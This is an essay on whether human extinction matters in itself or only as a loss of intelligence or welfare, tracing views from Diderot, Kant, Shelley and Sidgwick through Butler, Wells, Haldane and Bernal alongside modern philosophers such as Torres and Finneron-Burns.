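# Does human extinction matter in itself, or only as the loss of intelligence?

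## What could be bad about the end of humanity?

Human extinction is the permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens*. It could result from a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, or a slow fall in births that never reverses. Nearly everyone who writes on the subject agrees that extinction by catastrophe would be terrible, but they disagree about why. Some point to the eight billion people who would die. Others point to the people who would never live, the loss of the species itself, or the loss of reason, science and art, which nobody has yet found anywhere else.

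The disagreement matters in practice because some people now propose machines as humanity's successors. Someone who cares about human beings will judge such a future very differently from someone who cares about intelligence. The dispute also involves a historical claim that concern moved from the dignity of humanity to the value of intelligent life between the 19th and the 20th century, and that today's enthusiasm for machine successors grew out of this change. Both the history and the present dispute are hard to follow without a few distinctions.

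### Going extinct and being extinct

The philosopher Émile Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, separates going extinct, the process by which humanity dies out, from being extinct, the state afterwards in which no humans exist. This is roughly the difference between dying and being dead. A person can dread a painful death and feel nothing about the time after it, or can dread both. Torres imagines two people who both say that extinction by pandemic would be bad. One means only that billions of people would suffer and die early. The other agrees but adds that a vast number of future people would never exist, and may think this is by far the worse part.

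Someone who objects only to the suffering and early deaths holds what Torres calls an equivalence view, on which extinction is bad only to the extent that going extinct is bad. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reached a position of this kind in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017). She listed four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, bring existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She then applied contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. She concluded that only the pain, deaths and trauma could make extinction wrong, because people who never exist have no complaint and a civilisation is not a person who could have one.

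On an equivalence view, a war that killed everyone would still be the worst catastrophe possible. Its last victims might also suffer in a way that victims of other disasters do not, because they would lack the usual comfort of knowing that the world will go on. But if humanity ended because everyone freely chose not to have children, and nobody minded, nothing bad would have happened.

Many people find that hard to accept, and Andreas Mogensen gives a reason in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. Even if humanity survives, billions of people will die, many of them horribly and before their time. If only bad deaths counted, survival might therefore be worse than extinction. The difference seems to be that, in the ordinary course of things, others outlive those who die. Anyone who thinks this matters in itself holds a further-loss view, on which the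 absence of humanity is a loss in addition to whatever people suffer as it dies out. The best-known argument for this view is Derek Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everybody.

Pro-extinction views hold that it would be better for humanity to go extinct than to carry on. Some supporters think life contains too much suffering, and others think humans do too much harm to the rest of nature. Most of them condemn mass killing as firmly as anyone else. David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm, accepts extinction only if it happens because people stop having children. A pessimist may also consider an empty world the least bad option without considering it good.

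Torres compares these positions on a graph that plots the badness of a catastrophe against the number of deaths, assuming that each death adds the same amount. Nearly all parties accept that the line climbs steadily up to the last survivor. At 100 per cent, it levels off for equivalence theorists, jumps for further-loss theorists, and drops for most pro-extinctionists. The jump may be small or enormous, depending on how much the future would have been worth.

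The graph counts deaths in a catastrophe, so it leaves out a species that gradually dies out because its members stop having children. The positions are easiest to tell apart in this case. With no catastrophic deaths to count, the equivalence theorist finds nothing bad, while the further-loss theorist still finds the full loss that the graph shows as a jump.

### Valuing a thing for its own sake

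A further-loss theorist must explain what the loss consists in, and the terms for doing so are easy to confuse. Philosophers have traditionally used "intrinsic value" for the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, 2002), as if the two phrases meant the same thing. In *Two distinctions in goodness* (1996, first published in 1983), Christine Korsgaard argues that this treats two distinctions as one. The first is between final value, which a thing has if it is worth having for its own sake, and instrumental value, which it has as a means to something else. The second is between intrinsic value, which lies in the thing itself, and extrinsic value, which depends on something outside it.

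A family heirloom can have value that is extrinsic but also seems final. Suppose a woman keeps her grandmother's watch, which no longer runs and would sell for little. She would still refuse to swap it for an exact duplicate, so the metal and gears can't be what she values, since the duplicate has them too. She values the watch because her grandmother wore it. That is a fact about its history, so its value is extrinsic. Yet she doesn't keep the watch in order to get something else, so its value also seems final. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), a blog post on Korsgaard's paper, similarly argues that mementos connect people to someone they care about, and that people value this connection in its own right.

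Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) give more examples in *A Distinction in Value*: an original painting as opposed to a copy, a wilderness that humans have never touched, and a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. They consider the objection that the dress is only a means of feeling close to Diana. They reply that a wish for closeness may partly cause the admirer's attitude without making it instrumental, since she doesn't find the dress useful.

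Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen also think that Korsgaard reached the right conclusion by a bad argument. Korsgaard had reasoned that final value can be extrinsic because its source may lie in human desires. But they distinguish the source of a thing's value from the features that make it valuable. In chess, for comparison, the position on the board settles whether a move is legal, although it does so only because of a human convention. Similarly, people might confer value on an object purely for its internal features, and Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen would call that value intrinsic even though its source is outside the object. Final value is extrinsic, in their sense, only when people value a thing for its relation to something else, as they do the dress and the watch.

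Miles Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, denies that these examples work. He points out that Diana's dress would have a different value if she had been a villain, so its value depends on the value of her life. A thing is not valuable for its own sake if its value depends on the value of something else. Tucker calls this kind of value sentimental. The same objection applies to the grandmother's watch. It applies less to humanity, because Tucker allows that one might make an exception for a whole that gets its value from its parts. Past generations are part of humanity, whereas Diana was never part of the dress, so any value humanity has because of what they did does not come from outside it.

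So someone can value humanity for its own sake without claiming that humans have a special ingredient that no machine could copy, just as the owner of the watch can value it without claiming that no one could copy its gears.

### What would be lost?

One answer is that the continued existence of humans matters for its own sake, beyond any property that a successor could share. This may be called the human-specific view. If it means only that the species should survive, it is not very convincing, and Finneron-Burns uses three cases in *‘Humanity’* (2024) to show why. In the first, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but can never rebuild the population. In the second, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason, and with it complex language, art and science. In the third, every human life is wretched, for instance under a world tyranny. *Homo sapiens*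 survives in all three cases, yet many people would say that humanity was over, or at least that whatever made it worth saving had gone.

Someone who holds the human-specific view can accept this, because the existence of humans can be necessary to what matters without being sufficient. Johann Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that humanity has final value and that the fitting response is to sustain it into the future, but he wants to sustain a humanity that flourishes.

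Finneron-Burns's cases may also suggest that the species itself isn't what matters. Perhaps rational and moral nature matters instead, meaning the ability to reason and to act because something is right. Kant held that this nature has dignity, a worth that has no equivalent. Owen Clifton raises a difficulty for this answer in a paper in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, summarised by Queen's University. Critics of utilitarianism often say that we have reason to make people happy, not to make happy people. Clifton argues similarly that we have reason to make people rational, not to make rational people. The value of reasoning well is a good argument for schools, but it is much less clearly an argument for creating more people who can reason. Unless it is, it can't explain why their absence would be bad. Clifton, with regret, thinks this objection is stronger than the one utilitarians face.

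A third group of writers value intelligence, or welfare, in whatever has it. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, defends what he calls the welfare aggregation view, on which the value of humanity's future depends only on how many lives there would be and how good they would be. Others put intelligence first, and some define "humanity" so that intelligent machines could belong to it. These views are carrier-neutral, meaning that a certain property matters regardless of what kind of being has it. The appeal to rational and moral nature is also carrier-neutral if a machine could have such a nature.

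Intelligence and welfare are different things. A machine might prove theorems and design cities while feeling nothing. A universe containing only such machines would have no welfare, however intelligent they were.

### The replacement case

Suppose that over a century or two people freely have fewer and fewer children, and then none. Nobody kills anyone, nobody grieves over what is happening, and the last humans live long and contented lives. Machines at least as intelligent as humans carry on without them. The example involves a free choice rather than a sudden, painless killing because killing would cut lives short, which most people (though not Epicurus) count as a harm to the dead.

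Finneron-Burns describes a similar case, in which people have uploaded their minds to computers or an artificial intelligence has become conscious. These machines make discoveries, have a culture and feel emotions. They may well live longer than humans and never feel physical pain. The replacement case leaves open whether the machines feel anything, and some of the answers depend on whether they do.

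| View | What counts | The replacement case |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence view | Harm to people while humanity dies out | Nothing bad has happened |
| Further loss: the human species | Human beings, for their own sake | A grave loss, however well the machines do |
| Further loss: rational and moral nature | Beings that reason and act on moral reasons | No loss if the machines do both; a loss if they are merely clever |
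| Further loss: intelligence in any carrier | Intelligence | No loss |
| Further loss: welfare in any carrier | Lives that go well | No loss, and perhaps a gain, if the machines have good lives; an enormous loss if they feel nothing |
| Pro-extinction view | An end to suffering, or to the damage humans do | An improvement, unless the machines suffer or do as much damage |

The equivalence theorist and the believer in intelligence both accept machines replacing humanity, but they would disagree if the machines broke down the next morning. The believer in intelligence would then judge the handover a disaster instead of a success, while the equivalence theorist would judge the end of humanity just as before.

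Finneron-Burns thinks the survival of intelligent life without humans would be no better than extinction. She defines humanity as human bodies *together with* reason, culture and flourishing, so replacement by machines counts as its end. She admits that anyone who holds this view has to explain why human bodies should matter. She suggests that they matter to us because we feel a kinship with our own kind, even if they make no difference from the point of view of the universe. Whether this explanation is enough is much disputed.

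Two people who both want to prevent human extinction may give to the same asteroid-detection charity and sign the same petition against biological weapons, and not notice for years that they disagree about why extinction would be bad. They would disagree immediately about the replacement case, and also about what to do. Finneron-Burns points out that if human capacities are what matters, and if humans will almost certainly die out eventually, it may make more sense to get conscious machines or uploaded minds ready in time than to keep postponing extinction. Someone who wants to save human beings would see that plan as giving up on them.

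People may disagree about whether replacement by a posthuman species counts as human extinction. If "humanity" means *Homo sapiens*, Torres classes those who would welcome such a replacement as pro-extinctionists. Many of them would say they are working to prevent extinction, because their definition of humanity includes the successors. Torres concludes that "I oppose human extinction" is meaningless until the speaker explains what "human" covers and whether they object to the process of going extinct or the state of being extinct.

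## What did writers up to the late 19th century think would be lost?

Until the late 18th century few Europeans asked what the end of humanity would destroy, because few believed that humanity could end for good. One reason was Christian teaching. As Émile Torres explains in Salon's *We're all gonna die!*, Christians held that every human being is immortal, which implied that humanity is too. God's plan also required that there be people to judge at the end of time. To Christians, the idea that the species could die out was therefore almost a contradiction.

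### Why extinction was hard to conceive

Religion can't be the whole explanation, since some ancient materialists did not see extinction as final either. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities*, the historian Thomas Moynihan gives more weight to the principle of plenitude, the belief that whatever can happen will happen. On a stronger version, it will happen again and again, and on the strongest, everything possible is happening now and always will be.

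The principle rules out permanent extinction by defining the possible as what sometimes happens. Humans exist, so they are possible, and over endless time they must reappear, however long the gap. Aristotle argued that if species could vanish and never return, they would already have done so. The world is still full of species, so he concluded that they must be imperishable. Neither argument depends on humans being worth having. The Roman poet Lucretius expected our world to fall apart one day, but he also wrote that nothing in creation is the only one of its kind, and that other worlds have peoples of their own.

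Christian writers usually added that the world is always as full of good things as it can be. Around 1800 the theologian William Paley defended mice and mosquitoes by arguing that they fill places where no humans live, and so keep the world's value from falling too low. Alexander Pope, in his *Essay on Man*, thought that even the destruction of the Earth would serve a good end.

Someone who can accept the death of everyone on Earth because similar beings live elsewhere values a kind of being, and considers one population of that kind as good as another. The owner of the grandmother's watch would not feel that way about a duplicate. So the old confidence that humanity was permanent is not good evidence that people were attached to this particular humanity.

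Several discoveries gradually weakened the belief, as Moynihan (2020) recounts in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*. In the 1680s Robert Hooke and Edmond Halley suggested that ancient cataclysms had wiped out whole species, but few agreed. From the 1740s naturalists puzzled over the bones of enormous unknown animals from Siberia and America, and by 1800 Georges Cuvier had identified 23 extinct species. His work showed that a species could disappear, but not that humans would not come back or that there were none on other planets. Baron d'Holbach had already gone further in the 1770s, writing that if the Earth were destroyed, our species would disappear irreversibly with it.

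The belief that the rest of the universe was inhabited took longer to fade. Astronomers thought for a time that the asteroids between Mars and Jupiter were the ruins of a planet, which disturbed the philosopher William Godwin, who did not think God would leave any region of matter unpopulated. By about 1850, astronomers using large telescopes had found that space was mostly empty. Yet according to Moynihan, many people still believed in 1918 that something like humans would evolve again, much as Pierre-Simon Laplace had been confident in 1796 that civilisation would re-emerge after a collision with a comet.

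Torres puts the change later. Ancient Greeks such as Xenophanes thought that floods had killed everyone infinitely many times, but that people always reappeared. In Torres's account, the idea of permanent human extinction entered Western thought only in the 19th century, when educated people were losing their faith and physicists discovered the second law of thermodynamics, which implied that the Sun would burn out. D'Holbach doesn't fit this dating well, but a few people can have an idea long before it becomes respectable, and neither historian thinks that many took this one seriously before 1800. Diderot and Kant therefore wrote about a world without humans mostly as a thought experiment, whereas by the time Sidgwick wrote, physicists had estimated roughly when it would come.

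### Diderot's missing observer

Denis Diderot edited the *Encyclopédie*, a major French reference work of the Enlightenment, and wrote its article on encyclopedias. In that article, he said the aim of an encyclopedia was to collect the knowledge scattered across the Earth and pass it on, so that later centuries could use the work of earlier ones.

In the same article, Diderot asks the reader to imagine man removed from the surface of the Earth. In his view, nature would change from a moving and sublime spectacle into a sad and silent scene. Things would go on happening, but nobody would observe them. He writes that man's presence is what makes the existence of other beings interesting, and he uses this as a reason to arrange the *Encyclopédie* around human beings and their faculties.

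Diderot's wording leaves room for other beings to take humanity's place, though he sounds as if he thinks humans are irreplaceable. He removes "man, or the thinking and contemplating being", leaving a silent world without an observer. Anything able to think and contemplate could be that observer. A single "or" is weak evidence, and Diderot never considers who else might do the observing. Still, the reason he gives doesn't depend on the observer being human, and of the possible answers, his comes closest to valuing intelligence wherever it occurs.

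In a notice printed in a later volume of the *Encyclopédie*, Diderot imagines a revolution that ruins cities, scatters peoples and brings back ignorance. He adds that not all would be lost if one complete copy of the work survived. This is a comforting thought about the collapse of civilisation but not about extinction, because the books preserve nothing if nobody can read them. Again, though, Diderot's hope requires only a reader, who need not be human.

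### Kant on dignity and the purpose of creation

The claim that concern began with "the dignity of humanity" depends heavily on Kant, who gave dignity its best-known definition. Kant, in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), a book better known as the *Groundwork*, imagines a "kingdom of ends", a community of rational beings who live under moral laws that each of them could give to all. Everything in this kingdom has either a price or a dignity. If a thing has a price, something equivalent can replace it. If it has dignity, nothing can. (Thomas Abbott's old translation has "value" where the one quoted by McManus, in *Kant's Theory of Human Dignity*, has "price", which makes the contrast clearer.)

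Kant says that skill and diligence have a market price, because they serve people's needs, and that wit, imagination and humour have a "fancy" price, because people enjoy them. Keeping promises and being kind on principle have dignity. Cleverness therefore has a price rather than dignity. Another engineer could replace a brilliant engineer's talent for building bridges, but her capacity to act on a moral law that she gives herself, which Kant calls autonomy, has no equivalent.

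Kant thinks any rational being can have this capacity. He calls autonomy the basis of the dignity "of human and of every rational nature". He includes every rational nature because he thinks moral laws must hold for all rational beings, so they cannot rest on the peculiarities of human nature. He also took seriously the possibility that non-human rational beings exist. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* he wrote that he would bet everything he had that at least one of the visible planets is inhabited.

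For Kant, reason alone isn't enough for dignity, either. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The value of autonomy and the foundations of ethics* quotes lectures from 1784 in which he said that if only rational beings can be ends in themselves, this is "not because they have reason, but because they have freedom". On this view, a machine that reasoned faultlessly would have a price rather than dignity if it weren't free, but a free machine that could act from duty would have dignity even though it wasn't human.

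Even if people have dignity, it may not follow that the absence of humanity is bad. When Kant says never to treat humanity merely as a means, he means something in each person, not the whole collection of people. He also says that rational nature is not an end "to be effected", or produced, but one that we must never act against. This forbids killing the last generation, but it does not obviously require that generation to have children. Kant also thinks people should develop their own capacities and help others to be happy, but these duties too are most naturally owed to people who exist.

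Bader argues in *The dignity of humanity* that Kantian dignity is a status rather than a value. Being entitled to vote is also a status. It obliges officials to count a citizen's ballot but gives nobody a reason to create more citizens. If Bader is right, someone could accept everything the *Groundwork* says about dignity and still hold an equivalence view of extinction.

Five years later Kant came much closer to saying that a world without humans would be missing something. In *Methodology of the Teleological Power of Judgment*, the closing part of his *Critique of Judgment* (1790), he asked why living things exist. Plants feed the herbivores, herbivores feed the carnivores, and humans make use of them all. He called humans the ultimate end of creation "here on earth" because no other creature there forms a concept of ends. But he noticed that the naturalist Linnaeus could reverse the chain,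 so that humans exist to keep the numbers of other animals in balance. Usefulness therefore can't settle why there should be people at all. Kant answered that nobody can sensibly ask what a moral being is *for*.

Kant applies this to an empty world in section 86. Without human beings, he writes, the whole of creation would be "a mere waste, in vain, and without final purpose". He rejects the explanation Diderot gave, that the world needs someone to contemplate it. If the world has no point, contemplating it won't give it one. He also rejects happiness as the explanation. People want to be happy, but that doesn't explain why there should be people, and in a footnote he remarks that the value of life, measured by enjoyment, "sinks below zero". He thinks only a good will, which acts on the right principles, can give the world a purpose, and he considers a talented man without one contemptible.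 Kant offers this as the way human reason has to judge the world, and doesn't claim to know why the world was made.

On Kant's view, then, there is a real loss in being extinct, not only in going extinct. But when he says "men" in this passage, he adds "rational beings in general" in parentheses. He thinks rational and moral nature would be lost. If machines replaced us, creation would keep its purpose without any humans if the machines were free and subject to the moral law, but not otherwise.

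### Shelley and Comte on people

Mary Shelley was much less interested in what creation is for. In *The Last Man* (1826), a plague at the end of the 21st century kills almost everyone, and accidents and illness then kill all the survivors except the narrator, Lionel Verney. Moynihan calls the novel the first proper depiction of a catastrophe in which the rest of nature carries on without humanity.

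As the population shrinks, Verney says farewell to what is disappearing with it. He begins with public life and the love of liberty, then moves to the knowledge used to steer ships over the oceans, the science used to guide balloons, and machinery that could level mountains. Next he says farewell to eloquence, poetry, philosophy, architecture, sculpture, painting, music and the theatre. A reader could see this as a lament for civilisation, and most of the things on the list could in principle pass to some other kind of being.

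The last chapters make that reading harder to defend. Verney reaches Rome and finds the palaces, statues and libraries undamaged. He embraces the marble figures in the Vatican, but they are cold. He leaves messages in case anyone else is alive, then sails away with a dog and a few books to look for another survivor. He has the achievements of the species to himself, but he wants his family and friends or, failing them, any other human being.

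This is the most human-specific answer that any of these writers gives, but Verney's survival complicates it. His loneliness harms a living person and is part of the process of going extinct, so an equivalence theorist could count all of it. In his farewells, though, he mourns the arts themselves and not just his enjoyment of them. Shelley doesn't separate his suffering from the loss of the arts.

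She had come closer to the replacement case in *Frankenstein* (1818). Victor Frankenstein's creature is stronger than a man, teaches himself to speak and reads *Paradise Lost*. When he asks for a mate, Victor begins to make one but then destroys it, partly because the pair might have children whose descendants could endanger the human species. Victor later defends this by saying that his duties to his fellow humans came first because more happiness and misery were at stake. He sides with humanity against a manufactured rival, but for a reason that someone who counted only welfare could accept.

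Auguste Comte, the French founder of positivism, which holds that all real knowledge is scientific, made humanity an object of worship. In the 1850s he set out a religion of humanity with its own calendar, priests and sacraments. At its centre was the "Great Being", which he defined as the whole of human beings, past, present and future. He thought the dead survived in it as long as others remembered them and built on their work, and that they increasingly governed the living.

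Comte was more concerned with organising humanity than with its end, but his definition of humanity seems to imply that extinction would take the dead as well, if they live on only in later generations. That would be a further loss even if the last people died contented. It would be the loss of one particular history and the people who made it.

However, Comte's *Catechism of Positive Religion* (1852) excludes from the Great Being people who merely consume and contribute nothing, and admits animals that have helped humans, such as horses, dogs and oxen. He considers some of these animals more estimable than certain men. A useful machine might have qualified on the same terms, but in the replacement case no humans remain to be helped. Comte's answer is therefore specific to humans, although he revered a long collaboration led by humans, rather than the species as such.

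### Happiness and its opponents

The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick stated the further-loss view more directly than anyone before him. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he wrote that a universal refusal to have children "would be the greatest of conceivable crimes" from a utilitarian point of view. One person's celibacy is no crime, because plenty of others will have children. If everyone chose celibacy, nobody would die early or be forced into anything, yet Sidgwick thinks the result would be worse than any massacre that left survivors to rebuild.

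Sidgwick's reason comes from how he measured happiness. Utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, which he took to mean the number of people multiplied by their average happiness. A thousand people at a level of ten make a total of 10,000. Two thousand at a level of six make 12,000, which is better even though each person is worse off. On this view, population should grow until the total stops rising. If everyone refused to have children, the total would be zero for the next generation and every later one, so all possible future happiness would be lost.

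This happiness does not have to be human, since Sidgwick thought it arbitrary to leave out the pleasure of any sentient being. In the passage about the refusal to have children, he says he relies on the common belief that human happiness is superior to that of other animals. If that belief were false, or if happier creatures were ready to replace humans, the refusal might not be a crime, let alone the greatest of conceivable crimes. For Sidgwick, the loss would be one of welfare, whichever beings have it, and not of dignity. He also assumes that life is on balance worth living.

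Two German pessimists, Eduard von Hartmann in *Philosophy of the Unconscious* (1869) and Philipp Mainländer in *The Philosophy of Redemption* (1876), argued that existence holds more suffering than happiness and that it would be better for it to end. Mainländer recommended that everybody stop having children. Hartmann thought this would be useless, because he believed that an unconscious will at work in the world would produce humans, or something like them, again at the next opportunity, and the misery would start over. He hoped instead that conscious beings would one day bring the whole world to an end. Hartmann thus saw an obstacle in the return of humanity, which earlier writers had expected and found comforting. The pessimists and Sidgwick reached opposite conclusions about the value of extinction, but they all weighed pleasure and suffering in whatever has them, and disagreed about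 whether the total is positive. Kant had already granted that the total was negative, but denied that this settled the question.

### Was the prevailing view human-specific?

Most writers of this period who said anything definite did not value the human species for its own sake. Shelley and Comte come nearest to doing so, but neither relies on dignity. Kant does, but he extends it to any free and rational being. The claim that concern moved from "the dignity of humanity" to "the value of intelligent life" therefore starts from a famous phrase but is largely wrong about what it meant. Kant does differ from someone who values intelligence, because he values moral freedom rather than cleverness, but that difference has little to do with the human species.

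A handful of philosophers and one novelist are a small sample. Ordinary Christians were probably more human-centred than any of them, since they believed that God had made humans in his image and had a plan that required them. Religious writers still defend human dignity on such grounds. But people who were sure that humanity could not end had little reason to ask what its end would destroy, so their faith can't easily be counted as an answer.

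The other writers' terms can also be read too precisely. Diderot and Kant could move from "man" to "thinking being" or "rational being" within a single sentence because, on Earth, the terms referred to the same creatures. The test of a human-specific view is whether someone would still object to human extinction if equally capable successors were ready to take over. Of these works, only *Frankenstein* raises this question, which became pressing only after Darwin had made successors to humanity thinkable and Samuel Butler had suggested that they might be machines.

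## How did intelligence become the thing to be saved?

Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) made it hard to believe that humanity was permanent. Earlier naturalists had often explained the loss of species by violent upheavals, which might never happen again. In Darwin's theory, species die out all the time, even without upheavals, because others outcompete them, and he gave no reason to exempt humans. Harper (2021) writes in *Elites Against Extinction* that this made extinction "boring". Extinction eventually became familiar enough for *Punch* to print a cartoon about fashionable ladies and the extinction of egrets, which appears in the thesis *The Cultural Life of Extinction in Post-Darwinian Print Culture* (2018).

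Darwin also described how a species can end by gradually changing into another. In his closing pages he inferred that "not one living species will transmit its unaltered likeness to a distant futurity". Most would leave no descendants, and the others would leave descendants of a different kind. Suppose humans do leave descendants. Every generation has children who resemble their parents as much as children do now, but small differences add up, and after several million years nobody alive belongs to *Homo sapiens*. In this scenario nobody has died early or gone without children, and no one could say on which day humanity ended.

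After Darwin published his theory in 1859, it became harder to hope that humanity would survive without saying what about it deserved to. Even if everything went well, humans would eventually evolve into something else, so anyone who hoped for a very long future had to hope that something other than the species would last, such as a line of descent or a certain kind of mind. In his autobiography, Darwin grieved for descendants unlike himself, and for other animals, when he considered the physicists' prediction that the Sun would grow too cold for life. He expected man in the distant future to be "a far more perfect creature than he now is", and he found it intolerable that "he and all other sentient beings" should be annihilated after such slow progress.

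In 1863 William King proposed that bones from the Neander valley in Germany belonged to an extinct species of the genus *Homo*, so one kind of human had apparently died out already. Yet Moynihan finds that after 1859 the fear of extinction gave way to a fear of degeneration. Many early evolutionists thought of evolution as progress and trusted humans to adapt, but they worried that the process might reverse. Anyone with that worry believes that the species could survive but lose whatever was valuable about it.

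### Machines as the next rulers of the Earth

Samuel Butler read Darwin while farming sheep in New Zealand. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, he published an anonymous dialogue for and against Darwin's theory in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, in 1862. In June 1863 he followed it with a letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius".

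Butler wrote that plants came after minerals, animals came after plants, and now a "mechanical kingdom" had appeared. People keep and improve the machines that serve them best, which does for machines what natural selection does for animals. The pocket watch, for example, descended in this way from the bulky clocks of the 13th century. Since machines were improving much faster than animals, Butler concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

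Butler expects these machine successors to surpass us morally as well as in power, because they will feel no jealousy, avarice or guilt. But humans don't die out in his letter. They become to the machines what horses and dogs are to us, and are probably better off than in their wild state, since the machines will need people to feed them, repair them and produce their young. Without humans, the machines would be in serious trouble. So humanity loses only its freedom and its supremacy. To save these, Butler recommends "war to the death", in which everyone who wishes the species well should help destroy every machine.

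It is hard to take this as advice, because Butler also calls a watch a "little animal" and imagines a fertile union between two steam engines. Reviewers of *Erewhon* (1872), the novel in which he reworked the letter, thought he was making fun of Darwin. Butler denied it in his *Preface to Second Edition*, writing that he had "the most profound admiration" for Darwin's theory. He hinted that his real target was the "specious misuse of analogy" in another book, which he declined to name.

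In Samuel Butler's novel Erewhon, people have destroyed most of their machines on the advice of a professor, who admits that no existing machine is dangerous but fears what machines may become. The thought that his race could be superseded horrifies him as much as the thought that his "ancestors were other than human beings". His horror is specifically about the fate of humans, and Butler undermines it with this comparison, because any reader who accepted Darwin knew that the professor's ancestors were not human. People who can get used to having nonhuman ancestors can perhaps also get used to humanity turning into something else.

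Another Erewhonian replies that machines are extra limbs, so a man with a spade has lengthened his arm. On this view, machines can't replace humanity because they are part of it. Butler explained in his *Preface to the Revised Edition* that this reply came from a second newspaper article, in which he had looked at machines from a different point of view. He had tried out both ideas within a short time. He introduced readers to the idea of machine successors, but he never argued that people should welcome them.

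### Successors by descent

According to a *Biographical Essay* from Birkbeck, University of London, H. G. Wells, who had studied biology under Darwin's ally Thomas Huxley, imagined that human supremacy might end either because humans degenerated or because another animal replaced them. He described the second possibility in his 1894 essay *The Extinction Of Man*, arguing that the fossil record never shows a truly dominant species "succeeded by its own descendants". Instead, he wrote, some obscure creature usually takes over, and the dominant species vanishes along with most of its relatives. The possible threats to humans he proposed were giant crabs, octopuses that learn to eat bathers, the migratory ants of Central Africa, and a plague that kills everyone instead of the usual 10 or 20 per cent.

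Wells wanted to puncture the "excessive egotism" of an animal that can't imagine the world without it, and he never asked whether human extinction would be a loss. Eight years later, in a Royal Institution lecture called *The Discovery of the Future* (1902), he did say what he hoped would survive. He again listed ways everyone might die, including a collision in space, a new disease and the cooling of the Sun. He granted that science could rule out none of them, then added, "And yet one doesn't believe it". He called his confidence an act of faith. He now expected humans to have splendid descendants, though by his own earlier account of the fossils, no dominant species had ever had such descendants.

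Much of the lecture is an attack on Comte's religion of humanity. Wells argued that Comte could imagine nothing higher than man because he knew nothing of the immense past before human history. Someone who had grown up with Darwin knew that "man is not final". Wells thought too little of himself and his fellow creatures as a finished product to worship them, but he valued what they might lead to. He expected "our race and lineage" to produce minds able to understand us better than we understand ourselves, and one day beings who would stand on the Earth as on a footstool and reach out among the stars.

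The mention of lineage matters because Wells had already imagined superior minds with a different ancestry. Eisenstein points out in *The Time Machine and the End of Man* that the invaders in *The War of the Worlds* (1898) follow the same model as the remote human descendants in Wells's 1893 essay "The Man of the Year Million". Both have evolved higher intelligence and become globular creatures that are nearly all head. If intelligence were all that mattered, the Martians' victory should have offered some comfort, but nobody in the novel finds any. The Martians also kill people and drink their blood, which one can object to on any view. Still, Wells made great minds a horror when they came from Mars, although he had celebrated them as our descendants.

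The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane described succession by descent in much more detail in "The Last Judgment", from *Possible Worlds* (1927). Most of it is a broadcast to infants on Venus, about forty million years from now, explaining how human life on Earth ended. People there had taken their energy from the tides, which slowed the Earth's rotation and eventually brought the Moon so close that it broke up and buried the tropics under white-hot rock. They had millions of years of warning, but they lived for three thousand years each, were happy, cared mainly about art and personal relationships, and viewed the death of their species "with less aversion than their own".

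A minority decided that "though men died, man should live for ever". Over many generations they bred themselves to survive the heat and thin oxygen of Venus, and gave up individual happiness to do so. Their descendants lost the capacity for pity and heard the voice of the community constantly, even in sleep. They wiped out the native life of Venus with artificial bacteria. When the last ship arrived from Earth, its crew could no longer have children with the colonists, so the colonists used the crew for experiments.

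The Venusian narrator doesn't much regret the loss of the people of Earth, because "happiness does not summate". This directly contradicts Sidgwick's view that happiness can be added up. If the Moon had broken up harmlessly, humans might have lasted a thousand million years instead of 39 million. With the same population and level of happiness, Sidgwick would have counted about 25 times as much good, but the narrator thinks humans would have achieved no more. He values the cooperation of a "super-organism" and rejects an idea close to Kant's, remarking that his people "do not regard the individual as an end in itself".

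Haldane agreed with him only in part. In an epilogue, he calls Venus a "monstrous ant-heap" and places his own ideal somewhere between the two planets. But he also writes there, in his own voice, that humanity must either prove that the value of the individual is "negligible in comparison with" its cosmic destiny or perish with all its works.

Haldane and his narrator both care who inherits the universe. The narrator hopes that all usable matter in the galaxy will come under the control of "the heirs of the species" whose first home has just been destroyed. Mars has intelligent inhabitants in the story, but the narrator never considers leaving the galaxy to them.

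### Minds without human bodies

The physicist J. D. Bernal predicted in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) that people would settle space and then discard most of their bodies. In the chapter on the flesh, he observed that humans had spent thousands of years changing their surroundings but had hardly begun to change themselves. He expected that surgeons would eventually transfer a living brain to a mechanical housing, give it new senses, and connect it to other brains to form a compound mind. In the cold of space, he thought, there would be a growing advantage in "containing no organic material at all".

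Bernal also explained what such beings would be for, and came closer than anyone else in the period to treating intelligence as valuable for its own sake. He argued that humans developed intelligence to satisfy their hunger and other desires in a difficult world. But he thought a means could turn into a way of life, as when some primitive plants took up eating and became animals that lived to eat. Once everyone has enough food and comfort, humans may come to "live to think instead of thinking to live". In Korsgaard's terms, the value of intelligence would change from instrumental to final.

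Happiness mattered less to him. He suspected that people who could control their feelings would mostly settle for permanent ecstasy, but that the man of the future would probably have discovered that happiness "is not an end of life". At the end of the chapter on the flesh, he even allowed that humanity might dissolve into atoms communicating by radiation and that consciousness might then vanish. He would not say whether this was an end or a beginning. Anyone who values conscious experience, whatever carries it, would call that loss a catastrophe.

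Bernal called his scheme "a transformation of humanity" and gave it about an even chance. Perhaps a tenth of the population, the scientists and those who thought like them, would take part. The rest would stay on Earth, healthy and content, in what he compared to a well-managed human zoo. Butler had treated the same arrangement as a joke. Bernal noted that one could describe the split either as a new species leaving humanity behind or as a change in "the humanity that counts". If the two kinds could not share a world, he thought the more advanced might have to reduce the numbers of the others.

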